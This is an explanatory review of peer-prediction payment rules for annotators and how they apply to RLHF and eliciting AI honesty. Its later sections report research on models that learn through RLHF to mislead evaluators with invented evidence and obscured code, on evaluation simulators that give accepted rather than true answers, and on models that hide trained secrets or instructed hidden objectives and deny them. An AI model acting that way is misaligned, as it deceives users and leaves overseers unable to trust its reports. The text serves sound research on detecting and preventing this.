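The usual model, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes it, has two respondents and a number of tasks. Each task is an independent draw from the same distribution, and each respondent applies one fixed strategy, possibly a random one, to all of them. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists other standard assumptions, among them that respondents care only about their average pay and their effort, and that they cannot tell tasks apart before they see their signals. The methods differ in what else they need:

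| Method | Reports | Tasks and respondents | When honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | Two labels | Two respondents, who share a task and each do another one | If the others are honest |
| Correlated agreement | Any finite number of labels | Many tasks, unless the asker knows which labels go together | If the others are honest |
| Shannon mutual information | Any finite number of labels | Infinitely many tasks in theory | Whatever the others do |
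| Determinant score | C labels | Two respondents and at least 2C tasks | Whatever the others do |
| Surrogate scoring rules | Probabilities or two labels | Many tasks, with at least three respondents on each | Whatever the others do, if their mistakes are independent |

The phrase "whatever the others do" covers only strategies that treat every task alike. Real batches of AI answers rarely fit this model because they mix code with essays and short answers with long ones. Annotators can see these differences without reading the answers, so they can match their reports using those differences instead of their judgments of the answers.

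### Agreeing without reading

Suppose half of the AI system's answers are long, and length is unrelated to soundness. Alice and Bob both label the long answers "sound" and the short ones "flawed". Their labels always match on shared answers and match about half the time on different answers. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per answer, more than six times the 0.08 they would earn by reading the answers. If Alice starts reading while Bob still goes by length, their labels are unrelated and she earns nothing.

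The other measures also rank judging by length above honest reading. The determinant is 0.25, compared with 0.04 for honest readers, and Shannon's mutual information is 0.69, compared with 0.028. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what Alice does with her judgement of the answer. Length is a separate signal, on which she and Bob agree perfectly. Surrogate scoring rules would fail too. If everyone goes by length, the three rates of agreement are equal, and the company would conclude that its annotators never make mistakes.

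Expecting 80% of the labels to be "sound" helps only a little. Annotators could call the longest 80% of answers "sound" and still earn 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 points, four times what honest readers earn.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that no rule can solve this problem using only the respondents' reports, without knowledge of the prior. Its examples are students who grade an essay by its grammar and people who review a restaurant by its decor without eating there.

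Their proof is short. Suppose annotators can see at a glance whether an answer is tidily formatted, and their verdicts on tidiness follow the same pattern as their verdicts on soundness. Each annotator calls 80% of answers tidy. Any two annotators both call 68% tidy and 8% untidy, and they disagree on the other 24%, with 12% each way. The company would receive labels with the same pattern in both cases, so it would have to pay the same. Judging tidiness takes no effort, so every annotator would be better off if they all judged by tidiness. If an easily judged feature leads to higher payments than soundness does, as length does here, annotators would prefer it even if reading took no effort.

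The claim in the paper's subtitle, that peer prediction "makes things worse", applies to a company that can also have a trusted person check some of the answers. If the company pays a flat fee for unchecked answers, the checks only have to make reading worth the effort. If it uses peer prediction for the unchecked answers and everyone goes by length, the checks also have to make up for the 0.5 points that an annotator loses by reading. Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction requires at least as much checking as the flat fee whenever the effortless equilibrium exists and pays more than the honest one. Under natural conditions, every mechanism they knew of that needs no prior had such an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful.

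If a company checks nothing, whether peer prediction works better than a flat fee depends on why its annotators read. If they care only about money, a flat fee gives them no reason to read, while peer prediction at least makes honest reading an equilibrium. If some would read carefully anyway, a rule that pays more for judging by length could discourage them. In the Halloween experiment, players were far more honest on a flat fee than under any of the payment rules, which suggests this risk is real. But those rules scored one claim at a time and honest answers took no effort, so the result may not apply here.

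Honest reading is a fragile equilibrium. Going by length earns nothing when all the peers read, but if a share s of them go by length, reading earns 0.08 × (1 − s) and going by length earns 0.5 × s. Going by length therefore earns more once s passes about 14%, even before counting the effort of reading. Supporters of peer prediction can reply that annotators who never meet are unlikely to settle on the same feature. The Halloween players settled on gummy bears with less to go on, though they had many rounds in which to watch each other.

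In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, any chance of meeting a trusted peer, however small, rules out the uninformative equilibria. But their model has no features that annotators can judge with little effort, such as length. If annotators can go by length, the result no longer holds. With the same figures as above, honest readers have to make up at least 86% of the peers before reading earns more than going by length.

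Other researchers assume the problem does not arise. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators have nothing in common except the truth about the answer, and say that no mechanism can guarantee truthful predictions without this assumption.

A more practical defence is to remove the reward for features that the company can measure itself. For length, it could calculate the deduction by comparing long answers only with other long ones, and short answers only with short ones. Annotators who judge by length would then agree as often on different answers as on the same one, so they would earn nothing, while honest readers would still earn 0.08. Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism for rewarding expertise uses the same principle, paying graders mainly for what they add to quicker judgements. However, the company has to think of each feature in advance, and some are hard to measure, such as a confident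 tone or the verdict of a language model that the annotators have all consulted.

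## People whose judgements train AI systems

Once annotators have labelled or compared a set of answers, no later step of RLHF rewards accuracy. The reward model is trained to predict the annotators' judgements, and the language model is trained to raise the score the reward model gives its answers, whether or not the annotators were right.

The company can influence accuracy through whom it hires and how it checks and pays them. It often judges annotators by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI counted it against candidates if they agreed with the researchers' judgements less than 75% of the time. This test suited its purpose, because the researchers wanted annotators who shared their preferences, but it could not detect mistakes that the researchers also made.

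Labels can mislead when annotators don't make an effort, mistake convincing answers for good ones, lie to steer the model, or honestly disagree about what a good answer is. Peer scoring mainly helps with the first problem, lack of effort.

### Paying for effort

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as someone who judges some pairs of answers properly and chooses at random for the rest. The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the expert and annotator agree. This works badly for preferences because careful people also disagree.

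Suppose that in every pair of answers, 60% of careful people would prefer one answer and 40% the other. Two careful people then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An annotator who flips a coin for a fifth of the pairs agrees with a careful expert 51.6% of the time. The company would have to compare her choices with the expert's on about 170,000 pairs to tell her from a careful annotator, with a 5% risk of error either way.

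Real preferences are usually clearer than that, but on three of the four data sets Liu and colleagues examined, the best possible test would still need 100 to 500 checked pairs per annotator. They point out that a company that could afford this much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

One proposal is to show each annotator some pairs twice, instead of comparing their answers with those of an expert or a peer. A careful annotator with stable preferences chooses the same answer both times, while one who flips a coin for a fifth of the pairs does so only 90% of the time. This method does not penalise annotators for having unusual tastes.

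However, this check works only if careless annotators choose randomly. One who always picks the longer answer would pass it by being consistent. The company could also mistake indifference for carelessness, because an annotator who reads carefully but has no preference may choose differently the second time.

The company can then tie pay to consistency, either with a fixed bonus for passing a threshold or with pay that rises steadily with the score. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal contract in which the company can see effort directly. The company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/(I n) with steadily rising pay and 1/√(I n log n) with a threshold bonus, where n is the number of checks and I measures how much each check reveals about effort. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size with steadily rising pay, but only to about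 44% with a threshold bonus. No other contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than steadily rising pay.

A company can also base threshold bonuses on questions whose answers it knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) found in experiments that such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than ordinary attention checks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a substitute for known answers when the annotators are unpaid chatbot users. The company shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers.

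### Peer scoring for comparisons

Peer scoring needs some adjustment for preference data because the multi-task rules treat all tasks as interchangeable, but comparisons depend on each other. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, they probably prefer A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this pattern.

Suppose Alice compares answers A and B. The company finds a third answer, C, that one peer has compared with B and another with A. If Alice says A is better, she gains a point when the first peer prefers C to B and loses a point when the second prefers C to A. If she says B is better, she gains a point when the first peer prefers B to C and loses a point when the second prefers A to C.

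If Alice really finds A better than B, she has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If annotators never make mistakes and all rankings of the three answers are equally likely, C beats B with probability 2/3 and beats A with probability 1/3, so she expects to gain 1/3 of a point by telling the truth and to lose 1/3 by lying.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium under a broad class of preference models. Among equilibria in which all annotators follow the same strategy, none pays more than honesty, though reversing every comparison pays the same. They also test the payment rule on real data about sushi preferences and music listening. The data do not fit the assumptions perfectly, but the rule still gives a stronger incentive for honest reports.

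The theorem applies to annotators who can rely only on their judgement. If everyone picks the longer answer, their comparisons never contradict each other, and they average 1/3 of a point. Honest annotators who get each comparison right 80% of the time average only 0.12 points. The other multi-task rules have the same weakness.

### Annotators who use language models

A language model can give workers an even more convenient shared signal than length. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

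The survey also cites two estimates of how many workers use language models. A 2023 study estimated that 30–40% used them to produce text, and in a 2025 study 34% of participants on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, said they used them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI for parts of the survey itself.

These figures are for written answers. Copying may be more or less common when people only have to choose a label, but it is harder to detect. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed copying, the most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. Labels have no writing style, and annotators can avoid finishing suspiciously fast by waiting before they click.

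### Discounting what a language model would answer

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to detect copied labels. The company has a language model label the tasks, then groups the tasks by the model's label. It applies correlated agreement within each group, so the deduction uses only tasks that the model labelled the same way. An annotator's final score is the average of their scores across the groups, weighted by group size.

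Suppose a language model is exactly as accurate as the annotators in the annotation example. Annotators who all copy its labels earn 0.32 points per answer under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule but nothing under the new score. Their labels within a group are all identical, so they agree as often on different answers as on the same one. Annotators who read the answers and report honestly still earn 0.06 points, down from 0.08, because the model's label already predicts part of what they see.

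For honest annotators, the average score is proportional to

Σ P(z) Σ | P(x, y | z) − P(x | z) P(y | z) |,

where z is the model's label and x and y are the two annotators' labels. The inner sum runs over all pairs of annotators' labels and the outer sum over the model's labels. The result is zero if one annotator's label doesn't help to predict the other's once the company knows the model's label.

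The example assumed that the copiers and the company got the same labels from the model, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it gives an unusual label 5% of the time, and the company and each copier run it separately. Copiers now earn more than honest readers, at 0.070 points compared with 0.065. When the company's run gives the unusual label, the copiers still mostly agree with each other, and they are scored as if they had judged independently.

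Zhang and colleagues therefore prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every way of cheating, but it requires the company's labels to account for nearly all of the connection between copied labels and the truth, and between one copied label and another. If some connection remains, annotators may be able to gain by combining what they saw with what they copied, for example by reporting "sound" only when their own judgement and the language model's label are both "sound".

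The weaker guarantee covers only simple cheating, in which the annotator reports her honest judgement for some tasks and copies or guesses for the rest. Once the company has accounted for its own model's labels, two honest labels must be more closely related than two copied labels, or than a copied label and an honest one. Both guarantees assume that the tasks are interchangeable, and the method treats all annotators alike when estimating how often pairs of labels occur.

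Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on two collections of real labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people recruited on Prolific had compared pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, with two ordinary annotators and two experts for each of 10,461 pairs. The researchers also had five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, label the same material three times each.

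The condition for the stronger guarantee failed because copied labels remained related to each other and to human labels, even when the company and the copiers used the same model. When the models matched, the condition for the weaker guarantee held in every case except GPT-4 on the AI answers, where a pair of copied labels scored 0.256 on the formula above and a pair of human labels scored 0.225.

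The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied labels from the language model GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows the chance that a real worker scored higher than a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Expectation-maximization is a standard statistical method that estimates the true labels and each worker's error rates together.

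| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Expectation-maximization | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Preferences, 10th percentile of simulations | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

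The new score made a large difference for preferences, which are what RLHF uses, but little for the comments. Expectation-maximization did better when the copiers used GPT-3.5 on the preference data, reaching 0.96 compared with 0.91 for the new score. Ordinary methods also work well when there are few copiers or when each uses a different model, because the copiers then stand out from everyone else.

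The company doesn't have to run the language model on every task. Running it on half of them was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement. If the company doesn't know which model the annotators use, it can calculate the score with several models and take each annotator's lowest score.

These results show that the score can detect copiers when they are a minority, but nobody in the experiment was paid according to it. At most a fifth of the annotators copied, so most of a copier's peers had made their own judgements. If all the annotators copied GPT-4 on the preference data, they would score higher than a crowd of honest annotators, and anyone who started reading the examples instead would score lower than by copying.

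The method also depends on people being better judges than the model. If a language model always labelled answers correctly, human labels would differ from the model's only where people were wrong, and the score would reward annotators for making the same mistakes as each other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and intend the method for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts set the standard.

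### When convincing answers are wrong

Annotators who read every word can still approve a wrong answer, and RLHF can make this more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions with known answers and two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

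For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests in a larger set. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then judged answers and programs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

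| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

The models had become more convincing, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false answers. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. Nobody had instructed either model to mislead people or designed a reward to encourage it.

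The evaluators were paid more for accurate judgements. Those who judged answers to questions earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and a confident, correct judgement of a program earned $9. Peer scoring can only imitate this kind of payment because it has no answer key, and here even payment based on the correct answers did not prevent the errors. More time might have helped. The models were also small, and the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

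Convincing errors also weaken peer scoring. Suppose training raises the share of flawed answers that annotators judge sound from 40% to 65%, roughly as it did with the task-specific reward. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, annotators who read honestly would then earn 0.02 points per answer instead of 0.08, so the company would have to pay four times as much per point to make reading worthwhile.

The problem is worse if all annotators miss the same flaws. Suppose 80% of answers are sound, 10% have flaws that every annotator finds, and 10% have flaws that every annotator misses. The annotators miss half the flaws but always agree, so they earn 0.18 points per answer, more than twice as much as in the original example. A specialist who recognizes one of the flaws the others miss loses 0.10 points by reporting it and gains 0.10 by calling the answer sound.

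No other way of scoring the reports can correct such an error, because annotators would submit the same reports if those answers really were sound. The surprisingly popular rule can sometimes find a truth that only a minority knows, as with Maine, but if no annotator has noticed the flaw, the company can learn about it only from someone or something outside the group.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

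An annotator may want the model to favour her politics, her employer or her taste in prose, but most of the theory so far assumes that annotators care about their pay and not about what the company does with their labels. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care only about how the trained model behaves.

In one of their examples, one annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A rates 0.5 on both, while answer B rates 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, so the trained model gives A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the model gives B. The answer is then worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5, while its value to the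 other annotator falls from 0.5 to 0.

One person can do even more damage when there are more annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that for one existing training method, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, every strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit. They prove this by treating training as an election and applying a classic theorem on voting, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either can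 leave nearly everyone dissatisfied.

One proposed method is almost strategyproof under stronger assumptions. The developer estimates how much each annotator values each feature and uses the median for that feature. An annotator who already values brevity more than the median can't move the median by exaggerating that preference. Because the estimates are uncertain, the developer chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data.

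With k annotators, d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n). Average satisfaction falls short of the best possible by roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring factors that depend on how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Adding annotators therefore helps only if each one also makes many more comparisons.

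The method's main assumption is that training can adjust every feature independently. This seems unrealistic for features such as brevity and thoroughness, which usually conflict. It also assumes that each annotator's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems about the method but do not test it on real annotators.

Their method uses no payments, which they consider impractical in many applications. Peer scoring with payments could at least make lying expensive. If the company pays $12.50 per point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, as in the earlier calculation, an annotator earns $5 less on average by hiding a flaw than by reporting it. But falsely reporting a flaw in an answer she judged sound costs her only $1.25 on average. Losses of this size might deter someone with a mild bias, but not someone with a strong interest in the outcome.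 If a large group coordinates its lies, peer scoring may even reward the group.

### Minority views and unusual annotators

People who judge the same answers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Liu and colleagues say researchers have measured "noise" of more than 20% in many preference data sets, but a label counts as noise only if there is a right answer. People sometimes disagree even when there is a right answer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, different evaluators' verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of only 0.63.

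*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines disagreement among mental health experts who assessed AI answers. It attributes the disagreement to competing clinical philosophies, which averaging the experts' ratings cannot reconcile. It also cites an earlier data set in which demographic factors predicted how people judged the safety of AI answers.

People often worry that peer scoring punishes unusual views, but whether it does depends on why a view is unusual. In the annotation example, an annotator who finds a flaw is usually in the minority. Scoring rules that adjust for each label's frequency still reward her for reporting the flaw, because all annotators in that example judge in the same way.

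An annotator who knows in advance that her tastes are unusual can score higher by lying. Suppose annotators compare pairs of poems, and 20% of them always prefer the poem that the other 80% like less. Each group's favourite is equally likely to come first or second. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest annotator from the majority agrees with a random peer 80% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on different pairs, so her average score is the difference, 0.30. An honest annotator from the minority agrees with a peer on the same pair only 20% of the time, so she averages −0.30. If she can guess what the majority likes, she can average 0.30 by pretending to share its taste.

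So the worry is justified when people differ in lasting ways. Most of the theorems avoid the problem by assuming that annotators are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues, for example, treat each annotator's comparison as an independent draw from the same process. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, some real workers scored below the average cheater. The researchers suggest that these workers may have been careless or had difficult tasks, but a careful worker with unusual views could score just as low.

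Such people do better under some rules. The determinant score pays as much for consistently opposite labels as for matching ones, so the minority annotator could report honestly and lose nothing when the company pairs her with someone from the majority. But if her tastes were unrelated to the majority's, she would earn nothing from such a pairing. The company could compare her only with people who share her tastes, but it would first have to identify them. Showing her the same pairs twice avoids the problem, but doesn't show whether she chooses by taste or by length.

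Even if every annotator reports honestly, the company still has to decide how to combine their views. Suppose 70% prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A standard reward model scores A higher than B by the log of the ratio of these shares, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If training only maximizes the score, the language model always gives A. It would do the same if 51% or 99% had preferred A, because the minority's honest reports affect only the size of the gap between the scores.

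*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that this choice determines which interpretations remain available to the learning system. Methods that account for diversity can still lose it if they ultimately select one acceptable answer as the target. Some developers instead maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, and others train models that adapt to different users. Peer scoring offers no basis for choosing between these approaches, because it only gives people a reason to say what they prefer.

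## When the respondent is a trained model

Payment motivates an annotator by serving goals she already has, so she may stop reading the material if the company stops paying for accuracy. A training reward instead determines which behaviour training reinforces, whether or not the model has the reward as a goal or has any information about it. That behaviour remains after training ends and the rewards stop.

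*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses an auction to explain the difference. When the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, every bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to her, but only because the winner actually receives the object. A user who asks a chatbot a question gives it nothing in return, so the developer needs a model that stays honest on questions it was never rewarded for answering.

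Selection can also produce dishonesty that nobody planned. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI system might come to give false reports. The system might understand its situation and expect to gain from them, as an annotator would. Or developers might retrain it whenever they detect misconduct, until only the misconduct they cannot detect remains. This second process does not require the system to understand its situation. The equilibrium results for human respondents are still useful, because training is liable to reinforce a false report that is rewarded more than an honest one.

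### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the central problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). They asked how developers could train an AI system to report what it knows, regardless of how training shapes its inner workings. One danger they described was a "human simulator", a system that gives the answers a person would judge correct instead of the answers it has reason to believe. Friedl and colleagues turned this informal treatment into definitions and theorems.

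The formal version represents the situation as a network of variables, with arrows showing which affect which. Most variables describe the world, one is the model's answer, and one is the reward. A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to it when they act, and latent for them otherwise.

Suppose a model answers questions about weather reports that contain the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developer has the same reports, so she can check whether the model states the temperature correctly. The reports don't mention sunshine, so it is latent for both the model and the developer. The model may be able to infer it from the other measurements, but the developer cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

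The problem concerns variables that are latent for the questioner. The respondent may know more about them because it observes more. Astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet existed, but Neptune remained latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The respondent may also draw better conclusions from the same information. A drone's operator might receive all its laser measurements but be unable to turn them into the shapes and distances of objects. An annotator who reads an answer and misses its flaw is in a similar position.

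### Honest and truthful answers

In research on payments, a report is truthful if it matches the respondent's signal. Researchers who study AI models usually call such a report honest and use "truthful" for answers that are true. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the respondent considers most likely.

Their example is a football referee who has to decide whether a player was offside. If he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, he will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong because he lacks information. A second referee has perfect linesmen but mistakenly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest, but it is wrong because he has a false picture of how the world works.

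Friedl and colleagues prove that the two kinds of answer coincide when a model's observations determine the right answer and the model is capable enough to work it out. This suggests a simple training method of rewarding true answers. The method works even when the respondent has incomplete information. For example, a referee who earns a point for every call that a video review confirms does best to make the call he thinks is most likely to be right.

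A best guess conveys less information than a stated probability. A model that assigns a 51% probability to an answer being sound gives the same best guess, "sound", as one that assigns 99%. A proper scoring rule could elicit the probability, but Friedl and colleagues study plain assertions because language models mostly produce those in conversation.

They call a model robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however circumstances change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, and the developer checks answers against another weather station. A robustly capable model infers the wind from the remaining measurements instead of reporting "no wind". To do this, it must have learned what produces the measurements. Learning how an evaluator reaches her verdicts similarly helps a model adapt when its reward comes from her.

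### Two models that fit the same labels

Suppose a developer trains a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's verdicts as labels. The engineer is always right about the code in the training set, but some other code contains bugs too subtle for her to find. One possible result of the training is an honest model. Another is what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, which answers as its evaluator would judge correct. (They prefer this to "human simulator" because the evaluator may be a machine.)

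| Code | In the training set? | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Both models earn full reward in training. They differ only on the code with subtle bugs, which is where the developer most needs an honest answer.

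Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in the training labels, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The reward depends on matching the verdict, so a model must give the verdict to earn the maximum. A robustly capable model would also know the right answer, so its reply would be dishonest as well as wrong.

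The annotation example shows which mistakes count as learnable. Suppose the company trains a model to judge answers and gives it 1 point for matching an annotator's label. The model can recognize every flaw, but annotators call 40% of flawed answers sound. If every flaw has a 40% chance of being missed, the model averages 0.6 points for calling a flawed answer "flawed" and 0.4 for calling it "sound", so honest reports score higher. But if annotators have the same overall error rate because they always miss the same 40% of flaws, perhaps those in confidently worded passages, the model gets 1 point for calling those answers sound and nothing for reporting the flaw.

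If annotators miss more than half of all flaws, a model trained to match their verdicts can learn to call flawed answers sound, even when the annotators' mistakes are evenly spread. In one test by Wen and colleagues, evaluators came to approve 65% of wrong answers. A model given one point for each verdict that matched theirs would average 0.65 points for calling a wrong answer correct and 0.35 for calling it wrong.

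The developer might respond by training only on cases where the evaluator is certainly right. Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training cases. Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

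The proof compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the evaluator will accept. When the evaluator is always right, the same answers satisfy both goals, so a model that pursues either one earns full reward, and the developer cannot tell from the rewards which goal the model has learned. In new cases where the evaluator is wrong, the goals require different answers, and a model that has learned to give the answer the evaluator will accept does very badly at giving the one most likely to be true.

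The argument resembles the earlier ones about swapped labels and tidy formatting, in which the company had to pay two groups equally because their reports looked the same. More code that the engineer can judge would not separate an honest model from one that simulates the engineer. Labels from a specialist who finds the subtle bugs would, but they would not separate an honest model from one that simulates the specialist.

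### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. It relies mainly on the assumption of indifference, which means that for all the developers know, training could output any of the agents that do equally well on the training cases. Given this assumption, the proof only has to show that one of these agents is a simulator.

Real training procedures start from a particular network and make many small adjustments, so they reach some solutions more easily than others. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. It is hard to say whether they favour an honest model or a simulator. Both have to work out whether the code is correct, but a simulator also has to work out what the engineer would notice, which seems like extra work. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they have had plenty of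 practice at predicting what people will say.

The theorems also cover only feedback on the model's behaviour. If developers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, they could reward it directly for reporting them. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for practical work but offer no solution.

Other assumptions limit Theorem 5.1 in particular. It relies on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier theorem that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned the true causal structure of its environment. That theorem requires, among other things, that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward. A code reviewer whose verdict determines whether someone fixes the code doesn't meet this condition. Present models are also far from robustly capable in this sense, since they make mistakes about both the world and their evaluators. Experiments are therefore needed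 to find out how they behave after imperfect feedback.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could get information from models that denied having it. They trained three kinds of model to use a fact while refusing to reveal it. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The second followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but would not reveal them. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

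The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and received information from one of several elicitation methods. In the best methods, the researchers wrote the start of the tested model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. The methods worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

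Methods that examined the model's internal activity also helped the auditor, but less. One of them uses the model's intermediate calculations to estimate which words it is likely to produce. The model can refuse a direct request for the secret without using the secret, so its internal activity often contains no trace of it. In an earlier draft, these methods had seemed to work much better for the secret word. The researchers found that training on so few examples had biased the models' internal activity towards their secrets, and corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

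Cywiński and colleagues taught their models secrets in a single round of training on examples. They caution that a secret that arises during the long, mixed training of a commercial model could be more spread out and harder to find. The researchers also knew the secrets, so they could tell which guesses were right. An auditor without that knowledge could mistake an invented answer for a real secret, because a model with no secret might also complete the sentence "My secret is:".

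### Models trained to confess

Developers can try to train a model not to make denials, instead of getting around them. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this in *Spilling the Beans*, using questions with an answer key. They wrote 385 high-school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, 770 in total. The model answered correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. In both, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these conversations.

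They tested it on four much longer tasks, each with an objective that the model had instructions to keep secret. In one, the model booked travel for conference visitors but chose only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. In another, it tutored a user while trying to get her email address. Afterwards the researchers questioned it about its objectives.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective. The retrained model nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of confessions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. Under further questioning, the retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, this share didn't fall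 when the researchers gave the retrained model an innocent cover story to use if caught.

The 770 conversations were consistent with many behaviors, including admitting only to errors in school subjects. Training on them produced a much broader habit of admission, which is evidence that training favors some of these behaviors over others. However, questions about whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well than direct questions about hidden objectives, and opening with a free-form question instead of a multiple-choice one led to more denials. The model also continued to pursue the hidden objectives as successfully as before.

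The main reason for caution is that the objectives were written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report something it could read. It did so whether or not it had carried out the objective. A model might not have the same access to an objective it acquired during training.

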